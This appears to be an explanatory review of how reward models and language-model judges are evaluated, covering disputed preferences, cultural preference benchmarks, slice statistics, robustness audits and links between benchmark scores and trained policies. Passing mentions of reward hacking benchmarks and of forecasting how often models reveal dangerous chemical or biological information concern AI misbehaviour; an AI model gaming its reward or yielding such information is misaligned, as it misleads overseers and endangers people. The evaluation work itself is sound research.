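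The outputs of reward models and language-model judges give little indication of which pairs are disputed. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge on MultiPref, it chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and in 73.8% of the disputed ones. They also tested whether a small gap between two reward scores indicates a disputed pair. The AUROC for identifying strongly disputed pairs this way was 0.494 for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.400 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, both below the 0.5 expected by chance.

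They then trained a reward model to predict each response's average score and how much people's scores vary. This raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615, while accuracy stayed about the same as for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). Another model, which predicts how many people would give each rating, reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts disagreement, because the model has to pick a winner in every pair.

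### Pairs whose correct order depends on the context

Many disputed pairs have a clear answer once the labeller knows who is asking and why. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built on this principle, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while the one that covers the economics of the pizza business is better for a business competition.

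GPT-4 Turbo wrote over 20,000 cases in which the context determines which response is better. Every case has a partner with the same prompt and responses but a context that reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context gets exactly half the cases right. The context is a single sentence stating what matters (a criterion) or a description of the situation (a scenario). People who judged 100 cases of each type without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 97% of the criterion cases and 95% of the scenario cases.

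GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% as a judge when given a criterion and 74.8% when given a scenario, which suggests that working out what a scenario calls for was harder than applying a stated criterion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model improved from 74.9% to 96.2% on the scenarios after training on similar cases. Pitis and colleagues made the test fairly easy on purpose so that people would accept its labels. A model might also get many pairs right just by matching words, such as "nutritional" in both the criterion and the response.

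In a harsher test, judges were told that they were looking for bad examples and should give poor responses higher ratings. On the Preference Bench dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original preferences 86.5% of the time, down from 88.3% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, as it should when a judge follows the instruction. These models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

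Pitis and colleagues also show how two separate failures contribute to a reward model's error. Let Δ be how much more a person values response A than response B. Let c be the person's true context and ĉ the context that the model assumes, and write Δ̂ for the model's estimates. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Suppose the true difference in value between two responses, for a particular person, is 2. Given the person's context, the reward model would estimate 1.5, but without it the model infers the wrong context and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the responses and 2.5 from inferring the wrong context. A test that states the context measures only the 0.5.

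A model can sometimes infer the context from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs on behalf of five invented users, who are probably more consistent than real people. The team's reward model matched these labels 52.8% of the time with no information about the user, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 of the user's choices, and 80.3% with the true profile.

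### RMGAP's alternative preferences

*RMGAP*, in which each case has four responses in different styles, also states the preference in the prompt. Zhou and Li selected 3,371 prompts from existing datasets and kept about a third for the final benchmark. Each of the five style scales has five levels; the conciseness scale, for example, runs from "terse" to "verbose". Any two of the four styles in a case must differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on each of four scales.

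Language models also rephrased every request in two more ways. Two models reviewed the results, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems so that the responses differ only in style. A language model wrote each request to suit one of the responses, which makes that response the correct one, but no user has confirmed that they would make the same choice.

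Zhou and Li measure accuracy on pairs, accuracy on picking from four responses, and consistency, which is how often a model ranks the four responses identically for all three phrasings of a request. The table shows four of the 24 models and the scores a model would get by ignoring the prompt.

| Model | Pairs | First out of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
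| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each response separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Skywork and Qwen3-235B are about equally accurate, but rewording the request changes Qwen's ranking of the responses far more often. Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model good, as the last row shows. The two implicit reward models scored 59% and 56% on consistency, about the same as Skywork, but got only about 55% of pairs right. They may be consistent partly because the request has little effect on their scores.

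On *RMGAP*'s pairs, Skywork scored 73% in both chat and safety, 68% in writing and 66% in reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning is harder because mathematical answers leave less room for differences in style. The safety prompts are all harmless requests that sound alarming, because refusals tend to look alike. *RMGAP* therefore has no cases about when to refuse, which is a frequent cause of disagreement in MultiPref.

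*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a particular user's list of requirements instead of general styles. The chosen response follows the list, and the rejected one violates it. This can represent preferences that five style scales would miss.

### Preferences that differ by country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's choices from PRISM, a dataset in which participants chat with language models and score the responses. It covers seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada) and keeps each participant's conversations entirely in either the training set or the test set. It leaves out the United States and the United Kingdom, which it treats as representing majority opinion.

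To find preferences distinctive to a country, they used an existing "global" reward model. A test pair counts as "true country-specific" if the global model gave a higher score to the response the participant rejected. They then trained new models for each country. Their method, SCPO, mostly keeps the training pairs on which the participant and the global model disagree, but gives less weight to strong disagreements. In the basic version, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected response 1 point higher than the preferred one, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

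The table averages the results over the seven countries, with an older OpenAssistant model as the global model. The last row is for comparison.

| Model | All pairs | "True country-specific" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Trained on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on pairs the global model gets wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, tuned version | 63.4% | 28.7% |
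| Coin flips | 50% | 50% |

The global model scores 0% by definition, so its score doesn't measure how well it serves people in these countries. Any model that differs from it on these pairs must score higher, and coin flips would score far higher. The 63.0% in the third row is therefore less impressive than a rise from zero suggests, especially as the same model does worse than chance across all pairs. Oh and colleagues warn that a higher score on this subset isn't necessarily better.

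Under this definition, some preferences would count as "country-specific" even if none were. Suppose Chileans wanted exactly what everyone else wants. A global model with 60% accuracy would still get 40% of their pairs wrong, and all of those would count as distinctively Chilean. The size of the subset also depends on the model. On the same Chilean pairs, the OpenAssistant model gets 45% wrong and Tülu 3, a newer model, gets 36% wrong.

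A better global model wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger share of the subset would then be bad labels. Suppose again that there are no cultural differences and participants pick the wrong response by mistake 10% of the time. With a global model that is 60% accurate, about 14% of the pairs in the subset are participants' mistakes, and the rest are the model's mistakes. With a 90% accurate model, half are participants' mistakes.

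Some of the labels in PRISM look doubtful. In one Chilean pair, about why not to cheat in exams, the participant gave the two responses 94 and 93 out of 100, and the dataset treats this one-point difference as a preference. One response with an extreme disagreement score answers a question about slicing a cheesecake and then switches to computer code. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may be annotation errors, and say their subsets shouldn't be taken as authentic cultural values.

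They also avoided the circularity by testing on survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's collection of responses to opinion polls in many countries. They measured how closely each model's scores for the possible answers matched the share of people who gave each answer. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SCPO averaged 89.7 and the global model 83.0. The test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done well there on PRISM, and SCPO did slightly worse than the global model in Australia.

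A direct way to find national differences would be to show the same pairs of responses to people in several countries. If most Chileans chose one response and most Canadians the other, the difference wouldn't depend on any reward model. Comparing majorities would still leave out Chileans who disagree with other Chileans. Language would also matter, because all the PRISM data here are in English, while most people in Chile and Mexico speak Spanish.

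### Should a benchmark leave out contested cases?

Zhang and colleagues argue that tests of general ability should include only cases with high agreement. They studied WildBench, which uses a language model to judge responses to real requests, and ranked its prompts by how much people would probably disagree about the responses. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In another six, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. Developers may have good reasons to make a model refuse or ask for clarification, and the benchmark penalises the model for a policy that many users would accept.

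Land and Bikel give a statistical argument for the same position. A pair with two defensible answers may do little harm in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but a benchmark treats every label as the truth, so such a pair arbitrarily raises or lowers models in the ranking.

The opposing view is that cases on which people agree test only how well a reward model predicts majority preferences. Zhou and Li criticise existing benchmarks for assuming a universal preference. Removing contested cases is common and makes this problem worse. *RewardBench 2* leaves out disputed types of safety request, and the original release of HelpSteer2 dropped pairs with high disagreement.

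Filtering by annotator agreement removes some minority preferences from a benchmark and marks others as wrong. Suppose 10% of people prefer response B to response A, and a benchmark keeps a pair only if four random annotators all agree. It will drop 34% of such pairs. Nearly all of the remaining 66% will have A labelled as correct, because all four annotators will prefer B in only one of every 10,000 pairs. A reward model that serves the 10% well would lose points on every pair labelled this way, and the filter would make the labels look unanimous.

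Both sides have a point, because they want the score for different purposes. A pair on which either answer is acceptable can't be used to count a reward model's mistakes. But someone choosing a reward model to train a chatbot for millions of people needs to know which answer the model scores higher on those pairs, since the chatbot will probably learn to give that kind of answer.

A benchmark could serve both purposes by reporting agreed and contested cases separately and publishing every annotator's vote. It could score the contested cases by comparing the model's predicted probability with the share of people who prefer each response. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 62% is close, and one that predicts 95% is badly overconfident. Scoring this way needs many more votes per case than most datasets have, because if three out of four annotators prefer A, the true share could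 be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Cases need fewer votes when the prompt states the preference, as in *RMGAP* and RPR, because people can agree on what would satisfy a stated preference. But such cases test only preferences that somebody thought to write down, and real users often leave theirs unstated.

For some preferences, the person's own choice may be the only label available, and evaluators need to tell a lasting preference from a slip. They could show people the same pairs again some weeks later. If the two answers match on 80% of pairs and slips are independent, about 11% of single answers are slips, which evaluators can use as e in the formula for measured accuracy. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the true slip rate may be higher.

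## Measuring performance on small groups of rare cases

Even if every label is right, a reward model's score on a few dozen cases can be far from its true accuracy. In RewardHackBench, Liu and colleagues found that GRM-Llama3.2-3B preferred the better response in only 15 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs (21.4%), where the flawed answer drops proper caveats. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 32%, so the model is clearly worse than chance on these pairs, but 70 pairs are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely.

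### How many cases a test needs

If a type of case makes up 1% of traffic, collecting 300 examples takes about 30,000 randomly sampled prompts. Only the 300 need responses and preference labels, but a person or program has to check all 30,000 to find them.

If a model's accuracy on n independent cases is a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. The table assumes an accuracy of 75%.

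| Rare cases | Margin of error | Prompts to sample at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points | 3,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 10,000 |
| 300 | ±5 points | 30,000 |
| 1,250 | ±2.4 points | 125,000 |

Comparing two reward models takes more cases, because both scores are uncertain. If each model has its own random set of cases, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)) / (a₁ − a₂)²

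In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 cases per model, while telling 70% from 90% takes about 60. Small slices are therefore useful for finding severe failures but not for ranking models of similar quality.

The normal approximation behind these margins is unreliable for small groups of cases. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed cases, gives the same useless interval because every resample contains only correct answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. The Wilson interval, one of the better methods, gives 84% to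 100% for the 20 cases. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes it.

A reward model that makes no mistakes on 300 cases could still have a true error rate of almost 1%, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. In general, if a model makes no errors on n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n, so supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

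### Getting more out of scarce cases

Evaluators can label more rare cases than a random sample would contain, then correct for this by weighting each group by its share of traffic when they calculate overall accuracy. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of traffic and a reward model is right on 60% of them. A random sample of 3,000 cases would include about 30 rare ones, so the estimate of accuracy on rare cases would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If evaluators instead label 300 rare cases and 2,700 common ones, the margin falls below 6 points.

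The plain average of the second sample is 87%, which is too low for this service because rare cases make up a tenth of the sample but only 1% of traffic. Weighting each slice by its share of traffic gives 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 89.7%. The margin of error for this estimate is about 1.1 points, almost the same as for the random sample, so measuring rare cases more precisely makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. The method needs a good estimate of each slice's share, and the 300 rare cases must be representative of their slice. A keyword search that finds only the most obvious rare cases would bias the result.

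*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which evaluators draw extra inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweight the results to match the original distribution. Cases from undersampled groups get large weights, so a few failures among them can skew the estimate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test cases come from a suspicious group that makes up 1% of traffic, and the other 100 represent the remaining 99%. If the model fails on 500 of the suspicious cases, those failures add 0.56 percentage points to the estimated error rate. A single failure among the 100 ordinary cases adds 0.99 points.

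Testing two reward models on the same cases also saves labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so this removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. When answers are simply right or wrong, only the cases on which exactly one model is right affect the comparison. If those make up a share d of the test and the true gap is δ, the number of cases needed is about

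n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

If two models are 70% and 75% accurate and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 40% of cases, and the formula again gives 1,250 cases. If exactly one is right on only 15% of cases, about 460 shared cases are enough. McNemar's test applies the same logic to finished results. If exactly one model is right on 20 cases, and it is the same model in 15 of them, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Outsiders can run this test only if the evaluators publish the results for each case.

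Language models used as judges add another source of noise, because the same judge may give different verdicts on the same pair. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging is useful when cases are scarce and more verdicts are easy to get, but it can't make up for a group that contains too few kinds of case. It doesn't help with a scalar reward model, which gives the same score every time.

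All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but in many reward model benchmarks they aren't. *RM-Bench* makes nine comparisons from each prompt, and a model that fails one is likely to fail others. If results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the nine comparisons from each of 100 prompts carry about as much information as 265 independent ones, not 900. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence.

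The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. When the test contains paraphrases of the same question, the paper resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

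### Three ways to combine slices

An evaluator with results for many slices has to decide how to summarise them. Case-weighted accuracy weights every pair equally, slice-weighted accuracy weights every slice equally, and worst-slice accuracy is the lowest slice score. The table gives all three for five of the eight models in RewardHackBench, with each model's rank among the eight in brackets. The slice-weighted figures are averages of the 13 published slice scores.

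| Model | Case-weighted | Slice-weighted | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 (1st) | 82.7 (1st) | 60.9 (3rd) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 (2nd) | 82.2 (2nd) | 65.7 (1st) |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 74.2 (4th) | 72.1 (5th) | 21.4 (8th) |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B | 71.8 (5th) | 72.4 (4th) | 40.0 (6th) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 70.0 (7th) | 71.1 (7th) | 45.7 (4th) |

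GRM drops from fourth to last, while the small InternLM2 model rises from seventh to fourth. The top two Skywork models also swap places. GRM and FsfairX swap under slice weighting too, but the 0.3-point gap is too small to be meaningful with this much data.

None of the three columns predicts average accuracy on a real service, because that requires weights from the service's own logs. Worst-slice accuracy is more useful when any one failure would be serious, or when training might push a policy towards the cases where the reward model is weakest. But it depends on how the builders defined the slices, and it is also the noisiest of the three measures.

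### Why the worst slice looks bad by chance

If a reward model is right 75% of the time on every slice, its lowest slice score on a benchmark with 13 slices of 70 cases will average about 66%. With 50 slices of 20 cases, it will average about 52%, close to a coin flip, even though the model has no weak slice. Adding slices or making them smaller lowers the expected minimum, so worst-slice scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

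Picking the worst slice biases its score downward, but GRM's 21.4% is far too low for that to be the explanation. If a model had GRM's overall accuracy on every slice, its lowest measured slice accuracy would be about 65% on average. When results are less extreme, evaluators can remove the bias by picking the worst slice on one half of the data and measuring it on the other half.

Comparing many models on many slices creates the same problem. On hedge stripping, FsfairX got 28 of 70 pairs right and GRM got 15. If the models were equally good and their results were independent samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But eight models allow 28 comparisons, and someone who makes all of them will probably find a few gaps like this. Bonferroni's correction multiplies the p-value, here 0.02, by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.5. The gap between GRM and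 the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, which got 53 pairs right, would remain significant after any such correction.

Like Bonferroni, Holm's method controls the chance of even one false alarm, but it detects somewhat more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false. It sorts L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/L, where α is the tolerated rate, and treats the first k results as significant. For ten tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and six above 0.05, it finds four significant results at α = 0.05, while Bonferroni and Holm find two.

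Even large tests can fail to separate models with adjacent ranks. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant. He had only the total scores, so he couldn't compare the models question by question, and a paired test that did so might separate some of them. A slice of 70 cases is about 200 times smaller than MMLU.

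### Reward Auditor, step by step

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in one protocol. It tests whether a class of rewrites systematically lowers a reward model's confidence in the correct answer.

1. The evaluator takes labelled pairs and rewrites them in ten ways. Five change the prompt, by adding quotation marks or other emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random Twitter username, a random web link or typos. Five change the responses, by swapping in synonyms, lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, translating them, or translating them into a longer Markdown version.
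2. For each pair, the evaluator computes the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins. This confidence is M before the rewrite and M′ after it.
3. The difference Δ = M − M′ is positive when the rewrite lowered the model's confidence.
4. The effect size ê is the mean of Δ divided by its standard deviation, and the test statistic t is ê√N for N pairs. If confidence falls by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points over 100 pairs, then ê = 0.25 and t = 2.5.
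5. A permutation test shows whether t is unusually large. A computer flips the sign of each Δ at random and recalculates t, B times over. If c of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The reasoning is that if the rewrite had no systematic effect, rises and falls in confidence would be equally likely.
6. The protocol counts the model as vulnerable to a rewrite if the p-value is below α and ê exceeds a margin m.
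7. A modified Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for the ten tests. It estimates how likely each test is to have no real effect, and relaxes the threshold where effects seem common. With five of ten tests accepted at α = 0.05, the ordinary threshold is 0.025, but a test with an estimated 50% chance of no effect gets 0.05.

The permutation test uses only the signs and sizes of the observed differences, so it doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. Zang and colleagues found that these differences often don't follow one.

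### What the audit found

The team audited 26 reward models on *RM-Bench*. The table shows effect sizes for six of the models on the chat pairs, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Username | Synonyms | Markdown | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.16 | 0.27* | 0.91* | 0.46* |
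| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 0.50* | 0.33* | 0.01 | 0.55* |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.51* | 0.38* | −0.11 | 0.74* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19* | 0.45* | −0.49 | 0.55* |

Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did the same for 20, but extra emphasis affected only two. Of the 260 tests on chat, 107 gave significant results. Without a correction for multiple testing, about 13 would be expected to do so by chance if no rewrite had any effect. The text of the paper reports that 21 models were vulnerable to both prompt and response rewrites, but in its table only 15 models have significant results for both types of rewrite, and 22 have them for at least one type.

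Effects were much weaker on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective fields, but some models' confidence may already have been low there, since many do badly on the hard code and mathematics comparisons in *RM-Bench*. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a model can tell good responses from bad ones, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass all ten. Starling-RM-34B passes all ten on chat but scored only 45.5 on *RewardBench 2*.

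The audit uses a one-sided test that detects only drops in confidence. It therefore misses some sensitivity to style, such as the rise of almost half a standard deviation in the Skywork V2 model's confidence when the rewrite added Markdown. As with the rewrites discussed earlier, the method also assumes that the original preference label is still correct after the rewrite.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is safe. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has four effects between 0.17 and 0.20, none of them significant, while Qwen3-8B has a smaller but significant effect of 0.109 for synonyms. With the same number of pairs, larger effects should give smaller p-values, so the adaptive correction or differing numbers of pairs may explain the discrepancy. To support a claim that a rewrite makes no practical difference, evaluators need an equivalence test, in which the whole confidence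 interval must lie within limits fixed in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests.

The margin m also needs a clearer definition. Zang and colleagues first define it as a tolerable drop in confidence, then compare it with ê, which is measured in standard deviations. A uniform drop of 2 points with a standard deviation of 4 gives ê = 0.5. A drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.25, though most users would consider the larger drop worse. Reporting the average drop in points beside ê would avoid the confusion.

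The team also uses the audit to compare benchmarks and finds that *RewardBench*'s chat pairs expose more weaknesses than *RM-Bench*'s. Counts of significant results favour the larger test set, because t grows with √N. An effect of 0.12 gives t = 1.4 with *RM-Bench*'s 129 pairs and 2.3 with *RewardBench*'s 358. The summed effect sizes, which don't have this problem, were also larger on *RewardBench*, so the conclusion may still be right.

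### The link to trained policies

To test whether the audit predicts what happens in training, Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk on the chat pairs. With each one, they trained two policies from the same Llama 3 8B model, one with ordinary prompts and the other with rewritten prompts and instructions that led it to respond in the altered styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format and language.

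A reward model's risk had a rank correlation of −0.881 with the win rate of the policy trained on rewritten text. The change in the reward model's accuracy after rewriting had a correlation of only −0.261 with that win rate, which was not significant and in the wrong direction. Zang and colleagues conclude that falling confidence predicts poor policy performance far better than falling accuracy does.

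With ten reward models, the approximate 95% intervals for the correlations are −0.97 to −0.56 for risk and −0.77 to 0.44 for the change in accuracy, so they overlap. The selection also favours the risk measure, because the team chose models from the two ends of the risk scale but did not do the same for accuracy. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one, the correlation with risk would average about −0.76 even if the order within each group were random.

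The experiment also measures only how much worse a policy performs when trained on rewritten text than on clean text, using the same reward model. A reward model could do well on this measure and still produce two equally poor policies. The training prompts and the audit both came from *RM-Bench*'s chat set. The experiment is encouraging evidence that the audit detects something real about robustness, but it would need to be repeated with randomly chosen reward models and new prompts.

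### What confidence adds, and when it is comparable

Accuracy changes only when a rewrite reverses a ranking. If a reward model's confidence in the correct response falls from 95% to 60% on every pair, its accuracy stays the same, but one more small change could reverse many rankings. Confidence also gives more information per case than a right-or-wrong result, which helps when a group has few cases.

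Its weakness is that it depends on the scale of the scores. If a rewrite halves the gap between two responses' scores from 1.0 to 0.5, the Bradley–Terry confidence falls from 73% to 62%. Another model whose scores are all ten times as large would rank every response identically, but its confidence would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as ê does, removes only part of this difference because the formula for confidence isn't linear.

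Comparisons between types of reward model are harder still. For scalar and implicit models, Zang and colleagues compute confidence from the usual reward scores. If they don't have the version of an implicit model from before preference training, they use only the response's probability under the trained model. For generative models, they use the probabilities of the verdicts "A" and "B" after the judge has written an explanation, which may have nearly settled the verdict. They also tell generative judges to ignore length, formatting and language, but scalar models receive no such instruction. The effect sizes are therefore more reliable for comparing rewrites on one model than for ranking types of model.

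An evaluator can compare models more fairly by dividing each model's score gaps by a constant, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary pairs. This adjustment may not hold for rare cases. When LeVine and colleagues translated the responses, a reward model's accuracy fell while its confidence probably barely changed. It is safer to report accuracy, the share of reversed rankings and the change in confidence together.

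### Forecasting errors too rare to observe

If a reward model makes no serious errors on 300 prompts, the share of prompts that cause one could be anything from zero to about 1%. The chance of at least one serious error across 1,000 new prompts could then be anything from zero to nearly 100%. If each result is recorded only as right or wrong, narrowing these ranges takes more cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. They estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be 1 in 1,000 even if the first hundred outputs are harmless. They then convert p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the score exceeded by only one prompt in n rises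 linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. Then a tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log p from 6.9 to 4.6, or to about two thirds of its value. If this trend continues, p will be about 5% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

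The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in a larger set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and they are sensitive to the ten prompts used to fit the line.

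*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose risk is at most some threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The paper's test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original prompts, 7,725 in total, so its prompts are far from independent.

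The method could apply to reward model errors, but not directly. A scalar reward model always ranks a fixed pair of responses the same way, so the pair's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. The randomness has to come from the policy. For each prompt, evaluators could repeatedly sample groups of responses from the policy and estimate how often the reward model scores a bad one highest. They could then extrapolate from these estimates to the worst prompts in a larger set.

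This requires a correct judgment of every sampled response. For 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, that is 100,000 judgments, which is realistic only if a program can check the responses. Mathematics would be a good place to start. Many math problems would probably already have high error rates, so forecasting would be useful only for failures that are rare on nearly every prompt, such as giving gibberish a top score.

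Optimisation is a more serious obstacle. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they don't study changes in that distribution. Forecasting reward model errors also requires the distribution of the policy's responses to stay the same. Best-of-N with a fixed policy and a fixed N meets that condition if the prompt distribution doesn't change, but RLHF doesn't because training changes the responses. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method to monitor deployed models and updating the forecasts as new data arrive. During RLHF, developers would have to keep repeating the estimates on the current policy's responses, and each forecast would hold only until the policy changed appreciably.

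## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Someone who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher score will lead to better outputs. Researchers can check this by validating the benchmark. They score many reward models on it, use each one for best-of-N sampling or to train a policy, and calculate how strongly the benchmark scores correlate with the measured quality of the outputs.

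### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues compared *RewardBench 2* scores with results in use for 113 reward models, some of which they had trained. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. For each reward model, the team graded the response it scored highest on every prompt. The average grade correlated at 0.87 with the *RewardBench 2* score.

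That figure is high partly because the 113 models differed so much in quality. If r is the correlation in the whole group, and the scores in a smaller group are only u times as spread out, the correlation in the smaller group is about

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

as long as the relationship is linear and equally noisy at every score. With r = 0.87 and u = 1/3, it comes to about 0.5. Developers usually choose among a few strong models with similar scores, so the lower figure is closer to their situation.

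The result also depends on using a weak policy. The team tried stronger ones, but too many of their 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much. Tulu 3 8B SFT makes enough mistakes for the experiment to work, but using it makes the experiment less representative of current use. Groups of 16 responses are also too small to show much about one-in-a-thousand errors.

### Training results level off

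Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Training again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
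| Built on Tulu, training data includes the PPO prompts' source | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on data from another source | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row gave almost the same PPO results, although their benchmark scores were up to 19 points apart. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

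The published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between *RewardBench 2* scores and PPO results across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three models trained on reversed labels. The benchmark identified those three deliberately broken models, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to accompany worse policies.

The negative correlation comes from the mismatched models. The three built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and the strongest best-of-16 results of all 17, yet one of them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They saw a similar pattern with *RewardBench*, *RM-Bench* and another benchmark, so the problem isn't specific to their own benchmark. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of using the finished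 reward model.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training alone was enough to cause problems. The team didn't test more distant pairs, such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy, because models with different tokenizers are hard to combine in PPO.

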